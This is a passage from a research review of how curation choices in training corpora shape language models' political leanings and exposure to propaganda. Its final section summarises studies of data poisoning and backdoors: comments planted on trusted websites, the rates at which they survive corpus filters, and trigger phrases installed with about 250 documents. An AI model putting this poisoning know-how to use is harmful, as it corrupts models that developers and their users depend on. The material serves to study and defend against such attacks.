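The correlation is 0.8, although the strength of a stance in the corpus does not predict its strength in the model. If all eight issues described left-wing positions, the minus signs would disappear and the correlation would be 0. The real figure of 0.88 is therefore good evidence that corpora and models lean the same way, but weak evidence that a model copies the strength of each opinion from its data.

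The correlation also cannot show that a model got its opinions from its own corpus, because the corpora are so alike that the model's stances would match those of a corpus it was not trained on almost as well. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that changing the data would change the model. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on corpora with different political balances.

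The evidence that curation makes little difference is also mixed. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the paper describes as the least curated of the four, have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. The team's counts for the two mixtures used to train the earlier Olmo 2 imply ratios of 2.8 and 3.1, well above those for Olmo 3. The corpora also differ in age and sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any filter, but it suggests that a developer's choices can change the size of the imbalance.

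A chatbot's politics also depend on its training after pretraining. The examples that taught Olmo 3 to follow instructions contain 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the data for the next stage contain 4.5, although a smaller share of both is political than in the pretraining data. Rozado found a mild left lean in models that had only been pretrained and a stronger one in chatbots. He names Wikipedia, journalism and academic papers as possible sources of the mild lean, but notes that they make up a small part of open corpora and considers the question unsettled.

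### Whether reliability ratings take sides

A developer who removes websites with poor reliability ratings could change a corpus's political balance without meaning to. Critics say these ratings penalise conservative sites more. Defenders answer that the ratings measure reliability, and that unreliable sites are more common on the right.

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same argument on Twitter, using 9,000 politically active users during the 2020 US election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend Donald Trump's supporters as Joe Biden's. Trump's supporters also shared many more links to untrustworthy websites. This was true whether politically balanced or all-Republican groups rated the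 websites, and the researchers found similar patterns in data from 16 countries. As the Oxford Internet Institute explains, more suspensions on one side are therefore not in themselves evidence of a biased policy.

A neutral rule can remove a much larger share of one group's sites than another's even if the groups differ only slightly. Suppose the reliability of websites follows a bell curve on each side of politics, with the same spread, but one side's average is half a standard deviation lower. A rule that removes every site more than one standard deviation below the higher average would remove 16% of the more reliable side's sites and 31% of the other's. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, the shares would be 2.3% and 6.7%. A narrower rule therefore removes fewer sites overall but increases the ratio between the two shares.

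One objection is that these results depend on who decides what counts as unreliable. The ratings by Republicans partly answer this, because bias against conservatives is unlikely to explain them. Another partial answer comes from Community Notes, a feature of X in which users attach corrections to posts. A post counts as misleading when a diverse group of users agrees that it is, without any professional fact-checkers. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) found that users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

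Lin, Lasser and colleagues combined six sets of expert ratings and found that rating organisations also tend to agree with each other, so one unusual organisation is unlikely to be responsible for the pattern. The experts could still share a blind spot, since people with similar training may make the same mistakes.

This evidence also doesn't directly apply to a training corpus. The studies of Twitter and X measure what people share, but a corpus also contains pages that nobody shares. NewsGuard and similar raters mark sites down for poor disclosure as well as for false claims.

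Even perfectly fair reliability ratings could shift the political balance of a corpus. Suppose that a filter based on ratings removed 5% of the left-leaning documents in Dolma 3 and 20% of the right-leaning ones (both figures are invented). The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would rise from 1.77 to 2.10. The developer could give the remaining right-leaning documents 19% more weight, which would restore the old ratio without readmitting any unreliable site. But the developer couldn't use reliability ratings to determine whether 1.77 was the right ratio.

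### The court case over NewsGuard

In the United States, this argument has reached the courts. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued an order setting conditions on a merger involving the advertising group Omnicom. It also demanded documents from NewsGuard, whose reliability scores advertising agencies can buy. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. Its complaint calls the Omnicom order a blacklist and describes the demand for documents as an attempt to "burden and bleed" the company (NewsGuard, 2026). It argues that it is not the government's job to decide what balance of opinion private companies should express.

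The FTC says it is investigating collusion in digital advertising and is not retaliating against anyone (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*). The suspected collusion is an advertising boycott of conservative publishers (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Won't Quash NewsGuard Subpoena*). The FTC refused NewsGuard's request to cancel the subpoena. It assumed for the sake of argument that the Constitution protects some of NewsGuard's work, but said the company had shown neither a retaliatory act nor a link between its speech and the investigation.

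The FTC later withdrew the demand after a settlement that it believed had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse by discouraging agencies from buying its ratings. A lawyer for NewsGuard told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that a federal judge then denied an injunction against the FTC because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also questioned the company's lawyer about the harm.

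The case is about what a government agency may do to a company that rates the news, so a victory for either side would not settle whether NewsGuard's scores are accurate or fair to conservatives. The more immediate concern for developers is that a filter built on one company's ratings is exposed to that company's legal and business problems.

### Websites that remove themselves

Websites can also take themselves out of a corpus. Since 1994, site owners have been able to publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. A site that wants to keep Common Crawl away can include these two lines:

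```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names Common Crawl's crawler, and the slash in the second means every page on the site. An owner can also disallow a single directory, or set different rules for different crawlers, for example by allowing search engines but not AI companies. The file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore.

Publisher opt-outs are a natural experiment in source filtering. They remove whole websites, as a blocklist does, but the site's owner decides rather than the developer. Owners who opt out often have valuable content to protect, so the sites removed may be ones a developer would most like to keep.

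Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared news websites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable with sites it associates with misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the 3,179 reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler from all their pages, compared with 9.1% of the 493 misinformation sites. The shares fall to about 58% and 7% when every working site is counted, because sites without the file bar no crawlers, and misinformation sites lack one more often.

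Reputable sites quickly became much more likely than misinformation sites to bar AI crawlers. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the whole period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

Common Crawl's crawler matters most for open corpora. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites barred it. If a crawl would otherwise contain nine reputable articles for each one from a misinformation site, and the sites that opt out are typical in size, the opt-outs would raise the share from misinformation sites from 10% to about 17%.

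In addition to using robots.txt, a website can have its server refuse to send pages to any crawler that identifies itself as belonging to an AI company. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by posing as Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, and about 25% of reputable sites and 26% of misinformation sites refused their requests. When they used another Anthropic crawler's name, 18% of reputable sites and 10% of misinformation sites refused. Misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest, although the researchers did not repeat the test for Common Crawl's crawler.

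### Training without the websites that opted out

Common Crawl obeys a robots.txt file only when it visits a site, so if a newspaper opts out in 2024, its articles from earlier crawls stay in the archive. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what a developer loses by respecting such opt-outs retroactively. Removing every document from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025 cut FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, by 8%. The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and technology, and health. The share of personal blogs in the remaining corpus rose slightly.

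The team trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens for each. It trained a third on the reduced corpus after also excluding 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4% of the tokens. All three averaged between 42.5% and 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

Some of those tests could hardly have detected a loss. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing would score 20%, all three models scored between 20% and 21%. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50%, the model trained on the reduced corpus scored 57.5% and the model trained on the full corpus scored 52.2%. Without WinoGrande, the reduced corpus comes out 0.3 points behind instead of 0.3 ahead. The difference is small either way, so it is reasonable to conclude that opt-outs had little effect on general knowledge at this size.

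In a set of questions about particular kinds of fact, the model trained on the reduced corpus did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on statements altered to mislead a language model. Removing the news publishers caused no further loss on questions about recent changes in the world or about political claims.

To study specialist fields, the researchers took models trained only on permitted text and added back some of the missing websites for the last part of training. The table gives the results for models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in total.

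| Websites restored | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Public health and science claims | SciQ (school and introductory college science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 | 90.0 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 | 90.2 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 90.0 |

Only the medical sites made a clear difference in their own field. Restoring them raised scores on both medical tests by more than the noise, judging by the results for the other restored sites. With 100 billion tokens in total, however, restoring the medical sites lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points and raised the other test's score by only 0.6. The benefit may appear only after a model has learned enough to use such text, or the larger gains may be partly due to chance.

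Removing news sites probably had so little effect because much of their material also appears on other websites. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a sequence of 50 words with a document from the New York Times website. After the newspaper's own pages were removed, 0.267% still did, about three-quarters as many. The researchers read some of the matches and found that many were republished articles. Like blocklists, opt-outs therefore miss copies on other websites.

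The loss of information that only the New York Times had reported was harder to measure. On 1,000 questions drawn from the newspaper's articles, the model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained on the reduced corpus answered 27.5% correctly. This 1.4-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points.

### Opt-outs in a large model

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the same policy at a much larger scale when they built Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They listed the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, and checked their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site barred AI crawlers, they deleted its text from all their web data, going back to 2013. They treated a missing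 file as permission.

The opt-out policy removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. Apertus performs about as well as the best models with fully public training data, so respecting opt-outs is practical at this scale. But the team did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model with the deleted text included, so nobody knows how the policy affected performance. The team also removed the 5% of web documents that a toxicity classifier scored highest in each of nine languages, which makes it even harder to attribute any weakness to the opt-outs.

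### What opt-outs might do to viewpoints

None of these studies measured the effect of opt-outs on models' political opinions. Fan and colleagues tested whether their models knew facts, including political ones, but not which policies the models favored. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not compare left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Their reputable group contained only science publications and outlets near the political center, so the study could not measure the effect of strongly partisan but accurate outlets.

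Ceron and colleagues' figures for Dolma 3 allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. The 74 left-leaning outlets supply 1.09% of its documents and the 20 right-leaning ones 0.20%. If all 94 opted out and every article shared its outlet's leaning, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall from 1.77 to about 1.4. The real change would probably be smaller, since many of those articles are neutral and copies of others would remain. Removing unreliable websites might raise the ratio and opt-outs by large newspapers might lower it, so a developer who removed those websites and honored the opt-outs could end up close to the original ratio.

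Existing methods would be enough for a direct test. Researchers could run the political classifier on FineWeb-Edu before and after the opt-outs, then put the voting-advice statements to the models that Fan and colleagues trained on each version.

Outsiders cannot begin such a test for most commercial models because they don't know which websites the developer used. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks them to name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. With this list, anyone could look up the reliability ratings and robots.txt files of a model's largest sources, but they would still need samples of the text to estimate the balance of viewpoints.

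## Tracing state media and propaganda through reposts

Removing a website from a corpus leaves copies of its text on other websites, as Fan and colleagues found with the New York Times. The problem is larger for state media, because governments usually want other websites to repeat what these outlets publish.

### Matching web pages to known originals

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The team compared the corpus's 189.5 million Chinese documents with two sets of known originals. One held about 423,000 articles from party and commercial newspapers, printed from 2012 to 2022, that an earlier study had traced to government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the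 ideas of Xi Jinping.

Software split each document into words and listed every run of five consecutive words. It then measured the overlap between a page and an original by cosine similarity. If no run occurs twice in the same text, the formula is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the page × runs in the original)

Suppose an original has 400 runs, and a web page with 1,600 runs contains half of them. The similarity is 200 / √(1,600 × 400) = 0.25. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match, so this page would match even though only an eighth of it comes from the original. A higher threshold would miss many copies, because crawled pages also contain menus, advertisements and other articles.

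To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of texts and judged whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. At similarities between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% of the pairs and the other in 94.8%, and both found it more often at higher similarities. Some matches near the threshold are probably stock phrases. The assistants also found that many of the web pages had no single subject, typically because they combined several pieces. A match usually means that a page contains some state-written passages, not that it reprints a whole article.

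About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. When the team instead compared the documents with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% matched. State text was much more common on political subjects. Of the pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, with the highest rate for pages about plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pages about football and the weather had rates close to the average.

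Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the team looked for traces of the state texts in the developers' models. They took 1,000 20-word phrases typical of those texts and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Some of the state text had evidently passed the developers' filters.

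### What a blocklist would catch

Waight and colleagues also checked where the matching documents came from, using a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites plus every government address ending in gov.cn. Only 12.2% of the matching documents were on these sites, so blocking them all would still leave about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million documents.

The blocklist would also remove about 37 other documents for each matching one. The listed sites supply 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, or about 14.5 million, and a document on one of these sites is only about 1.7 times as likely to match as a document elsewhere (2.6% compared with 1.6%). Some of the other documents on government sites may be official text missing from the team's two collections, so the list may be less wasteful than it appears if the aim is to remove everything the state publishes.

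The copies are too widely scattered for a longer blocklist to solve the problem. The ten hosts with the most matching documents hold only about 21,000 of them, or 0.7%. Several belong to the party or the government, but the others include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a website for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think some copies come from outlets that have to print government scripts, but that most come from official phrasing spreading across the Chinese internet.

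The 12.2% is uncertain. The team probably missed some news and government websites, and about a quarter of the documents had no reliable web address. According to the project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, two of CulturaX's five collections lack usable addresses, leaving 141.1 million documents with them. A blocklist could not work on documents without usable addresses, so it would probably catch fewer than 380,000 documents.

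Researchers find less Chinese-language state media when they count websites instead of passages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for the addresses of state outlets. These outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages and 1.0% of the Russian ones. The two teams used different corpora and different definitions of state media, so the difference between this 0.2% and the 1.64% found by counting passages does not measure reposting.

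Blocking outlets removes a larger share of the text in languages with little text on the web. State outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and 58.5% of those came from outlets under government editorial control. Removing the controlled outlets would cut the Uyghur part of the corpus by about a tenth. In English, state outlets of all kinds supplied less than 1% of pages. The controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, partly because independent broadcasters opted out of crawling.

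These figures also depend on how the outlets are rated. State Media Monitor, the database that Li, Haider and colleagues used, reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025. The decision changed the label on 58% of the English-language pages from American state media, although their text had not changed.

### Two kinds of article from the same newspapers

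Waight and colleagues then tested whether scripted text changes a model's answers. They continued the training of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents:

- scripted newspaper articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- pages from CulturaX with little or no overlap with the state texts

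They saved a version of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They gave every version the same further training in following instructions, mostly in English, and then asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 model not trained on the extra Chinese text.

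All three sets made the answers more favourable, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. For example, the original model answered that China is an autocracy. After 64,000 examples of scripted news, the model answered that China is not an autocracy but a democracy. After the same number of unscripted examples, it also answered that China is not an autocracy, but described the political system as a hybrid. The model trained on general web pages still described China as autocratic.

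The scripted and unscripted articles came from the same 46 newspapers, so a filter based on the outlet would treat both kinds alike. About 5.6% of the articles were scripted. Dropping all 46 newspapers would discard about 17 other articles for every scripted one, while keeping them would let all the scripted articles through. Who wrote the text is more informative than which newspaper printed it, but the newspaper's name doesn't identify the writer.

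The outlet is still somewhat informative, since the unscripted articles also shifted the answers. The team matched the two sets only on broad topics, such as business and finance, so some of the difference in their effects may come from what the articles were about. Scripted news also made Llama 3.1 8B more favourable to China, so the general result does not depend on one model.

Waight and colleagues say their experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. They trained their models on the state text last, when it probably has the most influence, whereas a developer would usually mix it with other text. They also used LoRA instead of training all the parameters. The effect was weaker when the instruction training was in Chinese. However, their two collections contain only part of what the state writes or influences, so the true share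 of such text in CulturaX is probably above 1.64%.

Their tests of commercial models fit the same explanation but don't prove it. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China, compared with 53% for questions on other subjects. But people writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to state scripts. Censorship also removes criticism before a crawler can collect it, and filtering can't restore that text.

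### From a web archive to a model

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for Russian and Chinese influence operations in Common Crawl. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) focuses on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish huge numbers of articles with the help of AI. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to collect because it publishes a directory of its pages that crawlers can follow.

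DFRLab also tested whether such text had reached a model. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, in the version without chatbot training, the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and let the model continue the text. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced the article almost word for word.

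The same test gave mixed results for other operations:

| Operation | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on laboratories | At least 17 captures | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without article text | No |
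| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, distributed through Glassbridge | Yes | Yes, almost word for word |
| Pravda network | About 40,000 pages | Mostly too recent to test |

The Glassbridge news pages were empty because they load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Glassbridge's press releases don't depend on that script, so the crawler could save them.

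A page in Common Crawl may not end up in a model's training data, because developers filter and deduplicate the archive first. A model's failure to reproduce a page also doesn't show that the page was left out, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for one model with 6 billion parameters. DFRLab treats the failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News as a sign that archiving alone doesn't get text into a model, but the pages could have been in the training data without being memorised.

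A successful reproduction does not show which copy the model learned from. Llama's training data may have included the RT article from RT's own site, from a site that reposted it, or from both, and whether a blocklist would have helped depends on which. The reproduction also does not show that the model would repeat the story as fact when asked about laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab's claim that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models goes beyond this evidence. The 40,000 pages are a tiny fraction of an archive that adds about 2 billion pages in each release, though they could matter more on subjects that few other websites cover.

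### Blocking websites, then whole topics

Some developers already filter out Russian propaganda by website. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. The developers used blocklists of propaganda-linked websites, many of which are banned in the EU, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda when they examined the remaining Russian text.

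The team then filtered by content. Software sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words that tend to appear together, and the team deleted the groups whose typical words concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The team argues that Russian law punishes dissent on some of these subjects, so the text published about them is one-sided whoever publishes it.

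This filter selects by subject, so it probably also removed ordinary history writing and Russian-language criticism of the war. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance and public debate, for example from forums. They did not train a second model without the filter or test the finished model for political bias, so the effect of either step is unknown. They also did not trace where the remaining propaganda came from. Some of it may have been reposted from blocked sites, and some may have been written by people with the same views.

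Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much a blocklist of this kind misses. They collected 2,183 search results in nine languages for queries about 20 recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe. Trained readers judged whether each page supported the narrative, and 388 did. The team then compared a blocklist of known propaganda websites with methods that read the page:

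| Method | Flagged pages that support the narrative | Supporting pages found |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of websites | 43% | 35% |
| Small classifier trained on the readers' labels | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 69% |

Of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69% were on the websites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Having language models read the pages worked better than the blocklist, but the smaller models often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without supporting it. People also found this distinction difficult, and a third reader had to settle 16% of the cases. About half of the search queries used the propagandists' own framing, so these percentages don't describe the web as a whole.

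A page can support a Kremlin narrative without containing any Kremlin text. One of the missed pages was a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions were hurting Europe more than Russia. A filter that removed the commentary would be excluding an opinion because a foreign government shares it. To limit a government's influence on a corpus without excluding everyone who agrees with that government, a developer needs to know where the text came from.

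### Letting copies inherit their origin

Matching can recover that information. It reads the words of a page, as a content filter does, but uses them to find the source, and the developer then decides by source. A filter built on the method of Waight and colleagues could work as follows:

1. Collect texts whose origin is known, such as a state agency's articles or the archived pages of a banned website.
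2. Compare every document in the crawl with these originals.
3. When a passage matches, attach the original's provenance to it, next to the address of the page where it appeared.
4. Apply the developer's rule for that origin to every copy, wherever it is.

A state agency's article would then carry the agency's label even on a machine manufacturer's website. Instead of deleting the page, a developer could cut only the matching passage, give the page a lower mixture weight, or put the origin's name in front of it during training. Keeping labelled text may be better when much of the writing on a subject comes from the state, as with the Central Committee's plenums.

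Waight and colleagues used matching to measure the state text in a corpus but did not train a model with that text removed, so the benefit of such a filter is unproven. Matching also takes considerable computing time, which is why they compared a larger set of about 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua with only 5% of CulturaX. However, developers already run similar comparisons to find duplicates and could reuse part of that work.

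### How removing duplicates can lose the original

Removing duplicates can leave a text in the corpus under a reposter's web address instead of the original publisher's. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept the newest near-duplicate, regardless of website. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) kept the longest version of articles that several Swedish newspapers had published. A repost is often newer than the original, and it may be longer if the reposting website adds an introduction.

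In an invented example, a blocked state agency publishes an article, and four unlisted websites repost it. The result depends on the order of the steps:

| Procedure | Chance that the text stays in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Blocklist first, then keep one copy | 100% |
| Keep a random copy, then blocklist | 80% |
| Keep the newest copy, then blocklist | 100% if the newest is a repost |
| Give all five copies the agency's label, then blocklist | 0% |

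Deduplication can also distort counts of sources. Waight and colleagues warn that CulturaX may lack some Wikipedia pages because deduplication removed them and kept copies from other websites. The amount of copying varies widely between collections. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes a set of Armenian language models, one deduplication procedure removed 22.4% of an Armenian news collection but only 0.9% of a Russian one from the same crawler.

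A developer could list every address where a text appeared, but ordinary deduplication would still miss partial copies. If someone pastes an entire article of 400 runs into a page of 1,600, the shared runs are 400 / 1,600 = 0.25 of all the runs in either text, far below the usual threshold of about 0.8. The pair's cosine similarity is 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.2 that Waight and colleagues used.

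Lowering the threshold is not enough, because the software never compares most pairs. It gives each document a set of short fingerprints and compares only documents whose fingerprints partly agree. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, uses eight groups of eight fingerprints. Two texts with an overlap of s become candidates with a probability of

1 − (1 − s⁸)⁸

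The chance of detecting two documents as near-duplicates is 77% when their overlap is 0.8, but only about 0.01% when it is 0.25. After the Polish team removed near-duplicates, a separate test of 2,944 documents found that about 6% still had at least half of their text elsewhere in the corpus. A developer who wants to trace reposts would therefore need different settings from those used to remove duplicates.

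### Where matching fails

Paraphrasing quickly defeats a comparison of five-word runs, because changing one word alters as many as five runs. If someone replaces each word independently with probability q and keeps the length the same, the expected share of runs that survive is (1 − q)⁵. Replacing 10% of the words leaves 59% of the runs, 20% leaves 33%, and 30% leaves 17%, below the threshold of 0.2. A language model can rewrite an article this thoroughly very cheaply.

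A translation shares no runs of words with its original, so text matching would not link a Chinese article to its English version. Software that compares meanings could link the two, but it would also link independent reports of the same event. It would then have the same problem as the smaller models in *SWARM*, which confused writing about a narrative with supporting it.

Matching can also flag legitimate quotation. Suppose a fact-checker's 2,000-run article quotes a 100-run official statement in full. The similarity is 100 / √(100 × 2,000) = 0.22, so the article counts as a match although 95% of it is the fact-checker's own work. Recording how much of a page comes from the original would distinguish this article from a plain repost, but it would not help with a newspaper that prints a leader's whole speech so that readers can judge it for themselves.

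A match between two texts doesn't show which one was copied. A state agency may have reprinted a company's press release or another outlet's report, and every other copy would then be wrongly traced to the agency. Publication dates can help, but crawled pages often lack reliable ones. Matching also requires having the original, so it can't catch propaganda that first appears on a trusted website, such as a comment planted below an article.

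## Simulated attacks through trusted websites

A crawler saves a newspaper article and the reader comments below it under the same address. Many reputable websites publish text from unvetted users, such as forum posts, product reviews and encyclopedia edits. A filter that rates text by its website gives all of this text the website's reputation. A content filter usually scores the whole page, so a few planted sentences can also get a higher score because of the good article above them.

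Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change what the trained model does. Trying it on live websites could harm their users and anyone who later trains a model on the pages, so researchers have mostly simulated it.

### From a comment to a corpus

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. They assumed an attacker who can post on public websites but doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit. In saved pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, they replaced readers' comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the cleaning steps for Dolma 3, the main corpus behind Olmo 3.

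| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the blocklists and the rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the tests for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Each percentage is a share of what passed the step before. The last three multiply to 5.5%, so the overall result is

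0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of crawled pages. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, about half as much. The comparison is loose, because the 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering and Wikipedia's figure is a share of what remains afterwards. It also assumes that the attacker comments on every page that carries comments, which would be about 68 million pages in a release of 2 billion.

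The filters removed most of the pages, but seldom because of the planted text. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from the pages with planted comments significant. In one test, the planted comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page still scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic, probably because most of its score came from the rest of the page. When a language model repeatedly reworded comments to suit the filters, they did not get through significantly more often, perhaps for the same reason.

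The 3.4% is the least certain figure. Moderators and spam protection would stop some comments, and a saved page doesn't show how strict they are. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comment software accepted comments without an account. If the 3.4% includes pages that require an account, an attacker without accounts would reach about 0.03% of pages instead of 0.13%. The other percentages come from a single set of filters, and another developer's filters could be stricter or looser.

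### What planted comments do to a model

The team then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, with planted claims mixed in. The claims favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each test question, the researchers compared a model's probability for an answer favouring the planted name with its probability for the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text preferred the planted name 52% to 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference.

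When planted claims made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the planted name 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for its clean counterpart. Even at 0.001%, the figure was 63.7%.

The researchers then trained each model to follow instructions, using examples of chat and safe behaviour that contained no planted text. The table shows the shift in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size, with planted claims at 0.1%. The claims were written as a conversation between a user and an assistant in the first two columns of results, and as plain sentences without labels in the last.

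| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After | After, plain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | −0.3 |

Instruction tuning removed more than half of the effect in the smallest model and nearly all of it in the two largest. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of rivals, so the 2.6 points left in the largest model amount to fewer than two questions and could be chance. Plain sentences, the hardest format to filter, had no measurable effect in the two largest models after tuning.

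This is reassuring about one kind of claim in fairly small models, but it is weaker evidence about other planted behaviour. An earlier study, cited in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), found that a planted tendency to produce gibberish survived similar training in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

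Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a corpus, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by planting 100, 250 or 500 documents that teach a model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text, and repeated every run three times.

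The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In further tests, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, and the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

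The results from Graf and colleagues fit this pattern, although they set the amount of planted text as a percentage. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so multiplying the total by the planted share gives the number of planted tokens:

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 |
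| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

For a similar number of planted tokens, the shift was about the same even when their share of the corpus differed tenfold.

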